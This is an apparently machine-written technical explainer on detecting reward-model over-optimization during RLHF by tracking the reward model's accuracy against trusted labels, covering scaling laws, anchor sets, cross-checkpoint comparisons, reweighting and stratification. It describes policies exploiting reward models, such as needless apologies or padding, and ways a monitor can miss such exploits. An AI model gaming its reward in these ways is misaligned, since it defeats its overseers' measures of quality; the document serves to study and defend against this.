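# Monitoring reward-model accuracy during RL training to detect policy exploitation

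## Reward models, over-optimization and what held-out accuracy measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

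The reward model only approximates human preferences, so a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well without being better. One proposed early warning is a fall in the reward model's accuracy, which is how often its scores agree with trusted labels on comparisons it was not trained on.

### The three stages of training

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, the usual example of the recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. In the supervised fine-tuning stage, it trained GPT-3 on demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model answers in roughly the right manner, and both later stages start from it.

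For the reward model, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, or 36 for nine responses. The reward model is the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Most of the responses came from supervised models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

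In the reinforcement learning stage the policy writes a response y to a prompt x, the reward model gives it a score r(x, y), and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The policy does not maximize the score alone. It maximizes

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the current policy, π₀ is the supervised model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log term is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same penalty when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They wanted it to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and to keep its outputs close to those in the reward model's training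 data.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records which of two responses is better, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model turns such records into scores by assuming that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the score margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the labeler prefers A, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)) over all comparisons. The loss on one comparison is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the better response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 lower, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

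The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward of 3.2 can't be interpreted without other scores to compare it with. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

### Held-out accuracy

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines held-out accuracy as an average over comparisons that the reward model did not train on. Each comparison counts 1 if the labelled-better response has the higher score, 0 if it has the lower score, and ½ if the two scores are equal. On 200 comparisons with 140 agreements, 50 disagreements and 10 ties, accuracy is 145/200, or 72.5%. Because ties count ½, a reward model that gives every response the same score gets 50%, the same as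 random guessing would on average.

Whether a held-out accuracy is good depends on how often the labelers agree with one another. In a test with InstructGPT's labelers split into five groups, reward models trained on four groups predicted the preferences of the fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers whose data they had trained on. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the training labelers agreed with one another.

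Random noise in the labels can further lower the maximum achievable accuracy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled labels for 300,000 comparisons from the Bradley-Terry formula, using a large model's scores as the truth, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the noise-free ones. A reward model that reproduced the true scores perfectly would reach about 66.4% accuracy on those labels. A single held-out accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret, but a change in accuracy is easier to interpret when it is measured with the same kind of labels.

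Accuracy ignores the size of the margin, so ranking a pair wrongly by 0.01 counts as much as ranking it wrongly by 5. This is one reason why high accuracy is only weak evidence that the final policy will be good. Accuracy also depends on the set of comparisons used to measure it. The same reward model can score 72% on responses from the supervised model and much less on responses from a policy late in RL training, because the later responses may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

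### Over-optimization

Finding the point where a policy stops improving requires measuring its true quality repeatedly during training, and human labels are too expensive for that. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true improvement. They did this with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and uses the proxy to pick the highest-scoring of n responses.

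Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward followed

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,
- R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

with R(0) = 0. Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model (this β has nothing to do with the penalty strength above). In both cases the gold reward rises, reaches a peak and then falls. The stretch where the proxy reward still climbs while the gold reward stalls or falls is over-optimization.

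These formulas are fitted to data, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

In the reinforcement learning formula, gold reward peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1). It is still 98% of its maximum at 1.2 times d*, but falls to 61% at twice d* and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times d*. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to steps. If the fit holds, training for 20% more steps than it takes to reach the peak loses little gold reward, while training for twice as many loses a lot, so an alarm that comes slightly late would still be useful.

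Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, and so a later and higher peak. Training them on more comparisons also helped. Policy size hardly mattered, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of every proxy gain would be noise, but the expected gold reward would still rise whenever the proxy score rose. Because the gold reward eventually falls, Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxy must have other errors too, and they attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution.

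In these experiments, a model took the place of people. In the conference version of the paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) warn that this set-up gives only a lower bound on over-optimization. The set-up also leaves out any difference between what labelers choose and what people want.

Bai and colleagues (2022) made a related measurement using a real preference dataset. They split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other. Lambert reproduces their plot in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF.

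### Why this is not overfitting

Over-optimization is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy, as Lambert explains, has really become better at getting a high score from the reward model, but that score is the wrong target.

Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting can count as a special case of Goodhart's law (when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure), with the score on a finite sample as the measure. Overfitting can be detected by testing on examples held out from training. Detecting over-optimization requires a judge other than the reward model, because the reward model will give the same undeserved scores even on prompts held out from the policy's training.

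The reward model can also overfit. InstructGPT's reward model overfit after a single pass over the data when the team shuffled all comparisons together, but not when the team kept the comparisons from each prompt in one batch. Held-out accuracy is the usual way to catch this before reinforcement learning begins, and the monitor applies the same check during the run.

### What the reward and KL curves leave out

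The proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing a fixed reward model almost always improves the score from that model, whatever happens to true preference. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy score eventually grew roughly linearly with d, with no bend where the gold reward began to fall.

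KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has improved. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting either reward, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal at low KL. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain.

Could a team at least work out a safe KL value in advance? Aouad and colleagues have the most recent attempt. In their model a policy can gain at most

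σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

over its starting point, where K is the KL divergence it may spend, M the number of comparisons behind the reward model, σ the spread of true quality among responses, and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further KL buys nothing and risks over-optimization. They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and found that the highest gold reward grew about as √(log M).

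The exact form is uncertain. For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance and log M explained 99.0%. Under either form, the useful amount of KL depends on the data, so no single value marks the turning point. Also, p is an idealization that nobody can look up for a real dataset. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, with no reinforcement learning runs or human labels.

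The KL penalty does not solve over-optimization either. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, policies that reached the same KL divergence had the same gold reward, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Lambert instead writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL. Measurements support Gao and colleagues' view, though they warn that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

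### The idea of the monitor

The monitor tracks the reward model's accuracy alongside reward and KL. At intervals during reinforcement learning, a team collects comparisons between responses from the current policy and gets reference labels from a source it trusts more than the reward model (people, a stronger model or a checkable answer). It then measures the reward model's accuracy on these comparisons, separately for easy and hard ones. If accuracy falls while reward keeps rising, the policy may well be gaining reward through the reward model's errors. The team also keeps an anchor set, a fixed set of comparisons with fixed labels, and scores it again whenever it retrains the reward model. The anchor set can't detect exploitation of a frozen reward model, because the model's scores on the same responses don't change, so its accuracy doesn't either. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026)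 proposes a similar check, a preference evaluation with trusted labels inside the training run, but reports no results for it. Few experiments test the whole method, so most of the case for it has to rest on measurements of its parts and on arithmetic.

### A different "reward accuracy"

The reward accuracy logged during direct preference optimization (DPO) is different from the reward-model accuracy discussed here. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but the score of a response y to a prompt x is β ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which measures how much more likely the response is under the policy π than under the starting model π₀. The logged accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. These are normally the pairs the policy is training on, so the accuracy measures how well the policy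 fits its training data. At the first step, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every pair is a tie and the accuracy is 50% if ties count as half or 0% if only strict wins count.

High accuracy, even on unseen pairs, is weak evidence of what the policy will write. Razin and colleagues trained a small model in this way to tell valid Hamiltonian cycles (round trips through a graph that visit every vertex once) from invalid ones. It ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but produced no valid cycles when asked to generate them.

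DPO and related methods also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that GPT-4-judged win rates followed the formula Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, which had half the error of a quadratic fit. These runs also need an outside check of quality, which the logged reward accuracy does not provide.

### Where the monitor applies

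The monitor makes sense wherever a learned model supplies the reward. This includes reward models like InstructGPT's and generative judges, where a language model is asked whether a response is good and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. It also includes rubrics, where a judge model marks a response against written criteria and the marks are summed. Held-out accuracy is defined the same way in each case, but coarse marks produce many ties. With ties counted as half correct, a judge that ties on 40% of comparisons and orders 80% of the others correctly has an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68%. A change in how often it ties will change that figure even if its judgment on the remaining pairs stays the same.

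Monitoring reward-model accuracy does not apply to reinforcement learning that relies only on exact checks, such as a match with a stored answer or a set of unit tests. A policy can exploit a badly written test, but there is no learned scorer whose agreement with people could decline. When training combines exact checks with a reward model, the accuracy curve covers only the reward model. A team should plot the reward model's score separately, because a rise in the total reward may come entirely from the exact checks.

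## Choosing which comparisons to label during training

A frozen reward model has the same accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons at every step of training. If accuracy is 72% at step 0, it will be 72% at step 10,000, even if every response the policy writes by then is an exploit. Tracking this accuracy is useful only as a check on the software, because it changes only if someone has changed the prompt template or loaded the wrong weights.

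For accuracy to respond to exploitation, something in the calculation has to change during training. Held-out accuracy is a weighted average,

Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where cᵢ is the credit for comparison i (1, ½ or 0) and wᵢ is its weight, normally 1. A team can change the responses, the weights or the reward model. (It could also relabel the old responses, but that would measure the labelers.)

A reward model's accuracy on old comparisons is weak evidence of its accuracy on the responses a policy moves towards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which treats the method as a statistical problem, points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons in its data while optimization concentrates on responses whose scores are far too high. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues,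 2023) concludes that over-optimization is hard to detect during training without labelled data from the regions the policy is exploring.

A team can therefore keep an anchor set for a changing reward model, compare two responses from the current policy, compare the current policy with an earlier one, or reweight its old labels.

### Anchor sets

An anchor set becomes informative when the team retrains or replaces the reward model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a reward model before reinforcement learning and retrained it 19 times during the run. A retrained model can misjudge comparisons that the previous version got right, and scoring the anchor set with both versions will show this if the set includes such comparisons. Retraining can also shift or stretch the scale of scores, which makes margins hard to compare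 between versions but doesn't affect accuracy. After the initial labelling, each check takes only the computing time to score the set.

An experiment in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how retraining can do damage even with correct labels. It studied verifiers, models that each check one requirement of a task. One verifier checked whether a program for processing heart signals would fit a device's time and memory limits. By the end of policy training, few of the policy's programs broke those limits, so fresh data contained few failures for the verifier to learn from.

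The verifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, which is the same as its held-out accuracy on comparisons of one success with one failure. In one of four configurations, retraining on fresh outputs reduced the AUC on older outputs from 1.000 to 0.765, while the other three lost less than 0.01. Mixing in an equal number of older outputs kept it at 1.000 in all four. These verifiers were small classifiers, so a large reward model could lose accuracy for the same reason, but the size of the loss may differ.

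An anchor set should include comparisons from the starting policy, later checkpoints and every exploit the team has already found and fixed. New entries should form a separate block with its own accuracy figure, because adding them to the existing set can change that set's figure.

The anchor set contains only previously labelled responses. A new reward model can do well on all of them and still fail on what the policy writes next, so the team also needs fresh comparisons. If the team retrains the reward model between two fresh batches, the change in accuracy reflects both the new policy and the new reward model. Scoring the latest batch with both versions of the reward model separates the two effects, provided neither version has trained on that batch.

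### Fresh comparisons within the current policy

This design keeps the reward model frozen and changes the responses, drawing both responses in each comparison from the current policy. The scores of responses like these drive the next update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) defines reward-model accuracy on such pairs.

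Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how a reward model's accuracy depends on the responses used to train and test it. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from a public dataset and pairs written by the initial policy, then measured accuracy on both kinds, using a larger reward model's labels as the reference. The model trained only on public pairs reached 76.2% accuracy on public pairs and 58.7% on the policy's pairs. The model trained only on the policy's pairs reached 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. A team that compared the two models only on public pairs would therefore choose the one that is less accurate on the policy's responses, which are the ones it will score during training. These measurements were taken before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how accuracy changes over a run.

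There is also a theoretical reason to expect fresh comparisons to be informative. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proves that, once over-optimization has begun, a policy update that raises the reward also tends to raise the reward model's error on the policy's responses. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce hard test cases for the current reward model. The proof holds only locally and under several assumptions, so it doesn't guarantee that a given batch will contain such cases.

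Fresh comparisons need new labels at every check, and accuracy on them can fall without any exploitation, because the policy has improved. In another experiment by Cieślak and Łubiński, a language model learned to solve school maths problems and put the answer in a box, and an answer counted as a success only if it was both correct and boxed. The box verifier's AUC for separating successes from failures was 0.919 before the policy was trained and 0.506 afterwards, which is close to guessing. The verifier could still distinguish boxed answers from unboxed ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. But 96% of failed answers now had a box, up from 16%, and a box verifier cannot rank a boxed wrong answer below a boxed right one.

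If q is the share of failures that meet the verifier's requirement, even a perfect verifier has an AUC of 1 − q/2, which falls from 0.92 at the start of this experiment to 0.52 at the end. Failures that don't meet the requirement also become harder to find. By the end, only 4% of failed answers lack a box, so an auditor would have to inspect about 2,500 failed answers to find 100 without one.

A reward model scores the whole response, so its accuracy is unlikely to collapse this cleanly. The mechanism still applies, because a better policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, which leaves harder comparisons.

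### When accuracy falls and then recovers

Within-policy accuracy can also mislead in the opposite direction, by recovering while exploitation gets worse. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A simplified version of this case shows the problem.

Suppose every response either contains a needless apology or doesn't. The apologetic response always gets the higher score, and people always prefer the other one. When both responses apologize, or neither does, the reward model agrees with people 75% of the time. If a share q of responses apologize, two independent samples differ with probability 2q(1 − q), and the reward model is wrong every time they do. Its within-policy accuracy is

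0.75 × [1 − 2q(1 − q)].

Now compare the current policy with an earlier one in which a share p of responses apologized. The two responses are of the same kind with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), so cross-checkpoint accuracy is

0.75 × [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)].

With p = 1%, the two measures develop as follows.

| Share of current responses with the exploit | Within-policy accuracy | Cross-checkpoint accuracy |
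|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| 10% | 61.5% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 61.5% | 8.1% |
| 99% | 73.5% | 1.5% |

When 99% of responses are exploits, within-policy accuracy is back where it started, even though the reward model hasn't improved. Almost every pair now consists of two exploits, so the comparison that would reveal the error rarely occurs. A team that checks accuracy only occasionally could miss the dip.

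Casper and colleagues describe the same danger for reward models trained on fresh data. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data, while those it underrates disappear. These errors are hard to correct once the policy stops producing alternatives.

The table also shows that within-policy comparisons are worth keeping, because their accuracy falls faster at first. As the exploit spreads from 1% to 10% of responses, within-policy accuracy drops by 12 points and cross-checkpoint accuracy by less than 7, since both responses in a within-policy pair come from the current policy and either may contain the exploit. Cross-checkpoint accuracy keeps falling afterwards.

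The example assumes that apologies appear independently in the two responses. If the policy instead always apologizes on half of the prompts and never on the others, either both responses to a prompt apologize or neither does. Within-policy accuracy then stays at 75% throughout, even though half of all responses are exploits, while cross-checkpoint accuracy still falls to 37.5%. Real exploits raise scores by varying amounts, and some also fool people, but the example is enough to show that within-policy comparisons can't be the only measure.

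### Cross-checkpoint comparisons

The validation samples of Ziegler and colleagues are an early precedent for this design. At a constant rate during training, they sampled two responses to a prompt from the starting policy and two from the current one, and asked a person to choose the best of the four. They used these labels to estimate how often the current policy beat the starting one. They could also have used them to measure the reward model's accuracy, but did not.

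Each choice implies three comparisons, because the chosen response beats each of the other three. Two of these are across checkpoints and one is between responses from the same policy. Every comparison includes the best of the four responses, so they will tend to be easier than random pairs, and they are not independent. A full ranking of the four would provide six comparisons, with four across checkpoints, one within the current policy and one within the starting policy. One labelling task can therefore supply both measures, but labellers must read more per prompt.

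Late in a run, the reward model will usually score the current policy's response higher in nearly every cross-checkpoint pair, because training has pushed the scores up. When it does so in every pair, cross-checkpoint accuracy equals the share of pairs in which people prefer the current response, so it effectively tests whether training has helped. An accuracy of 70% then means that people prefer the current policy's response in 70% of pairs, and an accuracy below 50% means that they prefer the older policy's response more often, even though the reward model scores the current one higher.

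This makes low cross-checkpoint accuracy easy to interpret, but high accuracy can hide a problem. A policy may have learned to write clearer and more accurate answers while also padding them to raise its reward. If people still prefer its answers to the starting policy's 80% of the time, cross-checkpoint accuracy will be high. Within-policy comparisons between padded and unpadded answers would be more likely to expose the padding, as long as the policy still writes both.

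Comparing the current policy with a recent checkpoint is sensitive to recent changes, but that checkpoint may already share the exploit. In the apology example, comparing the 99% policy with the 90% policy gives an accuracy of 66.9%, only about 7 points below the starting value. The starting policy is a safer permanent reference, and the team can add a more recent checkpoint alongside it. The starting policy's responses can be sampled once and stored, so the main recurring cost is labelling.

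### Reweighting old labels

The remaining design needs no new labels. It keeps the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a prompt x with responses a and b, sampled independently from the starting policy π₀, the importance weight for the current policy π is

w = [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)].

If response a is three times as likely under the current policy as under the starting policy, and response b is half as likely, the comparison gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The prompt's probability and the labeler's preference cancel out because neither depends on the policy. Ackermann and colleagues derive this formula for retraining a reward model, but the same weights can be used to estimate its accuracy.

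With unlimited data this would give the right answer. In a finite sample, a few comparisons soon carry almost all the weight. The usual measure of the problem is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals the number of comparisons N when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that it is approximately N/ρ, where ρ is the average squared weight once the weights have been scaled to average 1.

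The loss is easy to calculate if the weights are log-normal. Suppose that, among the starting policy's responses, the log of each probability ratio is normally distributed with variance s². The ratios must average 1, which fixes the mean of the log at −s²/2 and makes the KL divergence per response d = s²/2. The average squared ratio is then e^(2d) for one response and e^(4d) for an independent pair, so

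ESS ≈ N × e^(−4d).

With 10,000 labels, a KL of 0.1 nats leaves about 6,700 effective labels. At 1 nat there are about 183, at 2 nats about 3, and at 5 nats none of practical use. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained towards a KL of 8 nats, which is far too high for this to work.

Real weights need not be log-normal, and another rule requires fewer comparisons. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in a fairly general setting the required sample size is about e raised to the KL divergence. For a pair of responses the KL is 2d, so reweighting needs only about 55 comparisons at 2 nats per response but about 22,000 at 5 nats, again more than the 10,000 available. The two rules differ on how soon reweighting fails, but neither supports using it late in a long run.

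A high effective sample size doesn't prove that the estimate is right, either. Suppose the starting policy apologizes once in a million responses and the current policy half the time, with the other responses in the same proportions as before. The 10,000 old comparisons contain 20,000 responses, and there is a 98% chance that none of them is an apology. If none is, every stored response is half as likely under the current policy as under the starting policy, so every comparison gets the same weight of 0.25. The effective sample size is then the full 10,000 and the reweighted accuracy is about 75%, while the true within-policy accuracy is 37.5%. You can detect the problem from the average weight, which should be close to 1. An average of 0.25 means that about three quarters of the current policy's pairs have no counterpart in the old data.

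Ackermann and colleagues dealt with unstable weights by raising them to the power 0.001 in all their language-model experiments. A pair that is 22,000 times as likely under the current policy as under the old one then gets a weight of about 1.01. This strong flattening was still useful for retraining a reward model, where some bias is acceptable if the resulting policy improves. In a monitor, it would bring back the original problem, because the weighted accuracy would be almost the same as the unweighted accuracy on the old responses.

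Reweighting also requires the probability of each old response under the policy that generated it, which a team may not have for purchased or public data. Early in a run, while the KL is still a fraction of a nat, a team can use reweighting between rounds of fresh labels. After that, reweighting can't replace new comparisons.

### Who supplies the reference labels

People, stronger models and checkable answers differ as sources of reference labels in their cost, their delay and their independence from the reward model.

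People are the most expensive and slowest source of labels. Ziegler and colleagues paused training whenever labels fell behind schedule, and tried to keep at least 1,000 requests queued for the labelers. If a run covers 1,000 steps a day and labels take two days to return, any alarm comes at least 2,000 steps late. Under the formula Gao and colleagues fitted, going 20% past the peak does little harm, so a run that peaks at step 20,000 could tolerate this delay, but it would be damaging if the peak came at step 2,000.

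Human labels are also noisy. When Ziegler's team members each chose the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with the hired labelers on only 38% of the sentiment tasks and 46% of the summaries of Reddit posts.

More seriously, labelers may not be independent of the reward model, which has learned to imitate them. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the labelers whose judgments trained it. Their summarization policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, possibly because some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The same labelers would have endorsed the reward model's high scores, so the monitor would have shown no problem. Casper and colleagues make the general point that training and evaluation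 failures are correlated when both rely on human approval. They also cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

A separate group of labelers with more time, better instructions or expert knowledge would help, even if they label only a small sample. Their labels can be used to check whether the cheaper ones are still reliable on the current policy's responses.

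Stronger models can label a batch in minutes at low cost, so a team can check accuracy more often and without pausing the run. But these models have their own biases. Ackermann and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured whichever response came first, so in evaluation they showed it each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as ties. A monitor can do the same, leaving those pairs out of the accuracy figure and recording how many there were. Whether the labels provide an independent check depends on how the team built the reward model. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the reward model's training data and judged the final policies. That fairly tests whether the policy learned to satisfy this judge, but a monitor built that way would miss exploits that fool the judge. Even two different models can share errors.

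Checkable answers, such as maths solutions or unit-test results, are the cheapest and fastest source of labels once the answer key exists, and they don't depend on anyone's impression of the response. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal-reasoning models, shows how quickly such labels can expose a problem. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was still below 0.01. A drop from 42 correct answers to 28 is noisy evidence by itself, but a larger test on 320 examples found accuracy 43 points lower after training than before. The study measured the policy's accuracy, not how often the reward ranked pairs correctly, so it supports the choice of labels more than the monitor itself.

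The team turns checkable answers into comparisons by pairing a correct response with an incorrect one to the same prompt. Pairs with two correct or two incorrect responses have no label. If the policy answers a question correctly 50% of the time, half of all pairs are usable. At 95%, only 9.5% are, so the team needs more samples to get the same number of comparisons as the policy improves. Correctness is also only one part of quality. A reward model can rank every right answer above every wrong one and still overrate flattery on open-ended questions, which have no answer key.

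For most runs, it is sensible to have a stronger model label comparisons frequently, have people label a smaller random sample of the same comparisons, and use checkable answers wherever the task allows. The team should keep the accuracy figures from each source separate, because in a combined figure, a change in the mix of label sources can look like a change in the reward model.

### Sampling prompts and keeping the data separate

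Prompts should come from the set the policy trains on, because that is where the reward model supplies its reward. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy on a general benchmark can mislead when its prompts or responses differ from those in training. A good default is a random sample of the training prompts, with a fixed share for each type of task so that a batch with more coding questions isn't mistaken for a drop in accuracy. Repeating some prompts at every checkpoint makes comparisons over time less noisy, and adding new ones each time helps in case the repeated prompts miss the exploit.

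The sampling settings should also match those used in training. Ackermann and colleagues generated training responses at a temperature of 0.7 but evaluated their policies at 0.01, which makes generation almost deterministic. Such a low temperature is reasonable for judging a policy's typical output but would be useless for within-policy comparisons, because the two responses would often be nearly identical.

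Random sampling finds rare exploits slowly. In the apology example, a batch of 200 within-policy comparisons contains only about four mixed pairs when 1% of responses apologize. A team can add a targeted batch by pairing each of the highest-scoring responses with an ordinary response to the same prompt. In the example, this would find the exploit at once. But choosing responses for their high scores also selects those that the reward model overrates by chance, so accuracy on the targeted batch will be low even when the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. The team should plot this accuracy separately and compare it with accuracy on a batch chosen the same way at the start of training.

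Finally, the reward model must not train on a comparison until the team has used it for monitoring. Ziegler and colleagues added their validation samples to the reward model's training data. They could do this because each sample served only to evaluate the policy at that moment. A team monitoring accuracy can do the same if it scores each new batch with the current reward model and records the result before releasing the batch for training. After that, accuracy on the batch measures how well later reward models fit their training data.

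This order lets a team that already collects fresh labels for retraining use each label twice, so monitoring requires fewer extra labels than it first appears. The team should split the data by prompt, because training on one comparison may inflate the reward model's accuracy on another with the same prompt or a shared response. However, comparisons in the anchor set, and near-copies of them, must stay out of training permanently. Otherwise, the accuracy of a retrained reward model will rise simply because it has memorized the labels.

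## Sorting comparisons by difficulty

Some comparisons are easy because one response is plainly better, and others are hard because the two are close in quality. A reward model is usually much more accurate on the easy ones, so its accuracy on a batch depends partly on the batch's mix of the two. That mix changes during reinforcement learning because the policy generating the responses changes.

Suppose a reward model ranks 90% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones correctly. On a batch split evenly between the two, its accuracy is 75%. Later in the run, the policy makes fewer obvious mistakes, so only 20% of the comparisons are easy. Accuracy is now 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60%, or 66%, although the reward model is as accurate as before on each kind. A team that tracks only the average would see a 9-point fall and might stop a healthy run.

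The average can also stay level when the policy has found an exploit. Suppose accuracy on easy comparisons drops from 90% to 80% after the policy finds one. If the share of easy comparisons rises to 80% over the same period, the average is 76%, one point higher than at the start. That share can rise when, for example, the team compares the current policy with the starting one and the two become less alike.

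### The fixed-weight average

The remedy is to measure accuracy separately in each difficulty stratum, meaning a group of comparisons of similar difficulty, and to combine the results with weights that stay the same for the whole run:

fixed-weight accuracy = Σ WₖAₖ

Here Aₖ is the accuracy in stratum k and Wₖ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Demographers use the same method to compare death rates between countries with different age structures. With weights of 50% each, the example becomes:

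| | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Share of easy comparisons | Plain average | Fixed-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 90% | 60% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Only the mix has changed | 90% | 60% | 20% | 66% | 75% |
| Exploit, with an easier mix | 80% | 60% | 80% | 76% | 70% |

The natural weights are each stratum's share of the first batch. The two averages then start equal, and any later gap between them comes from a change in the mix. A team that worries mainly about gross errors could give the easy stratum more weight, as long as it chooses the weights before the run, so that the curves can't influence the choice.

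Fixed weights correct only for shifts between strata. If the hard stratum goes from fairly close pairs to nearly indistinguishable ones, its accuracy will fall even though its weight is constant. Narrower strata reduce this problem, but each one needs enough labels. If a stratum shrinks to a handful of comparisons, its measured accuracy becomes very noisy, which makes the fixed-weight average noisier too.

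A team that can't keep the mix of tasks constant in its sampled prompts should give task types fixed weights as well. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models' preferences with people's choices, excluding ties. The publicly available model agreed with people on 57.3% of 195 coding comparisons and 70.8% of 120 maths comparisons. If a batch changed from all coding to all maths, measured accuracy would rise by 13.5 points without any change in the reward model, and many real problems would lower accuracy by less than that.

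### Llama 2's accuracy by rating

The best-known figures for accuracy by difficulty come from Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2. Its annotators chose the better of two responses and then rated the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested each on both kinds of data.

| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
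|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety data | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness model, safety data | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety model, helpfulness data | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |

In every row, accuracy falls steadily from the clearest preferences to the weakest, where it is close to chance. The overall figures average over this wide spread. If a batch of helpfulness comparisons shifted from "better" to "slightly better", the helpfulness model's measured accuracy would drop by 6.6 points even if the model had not changed.

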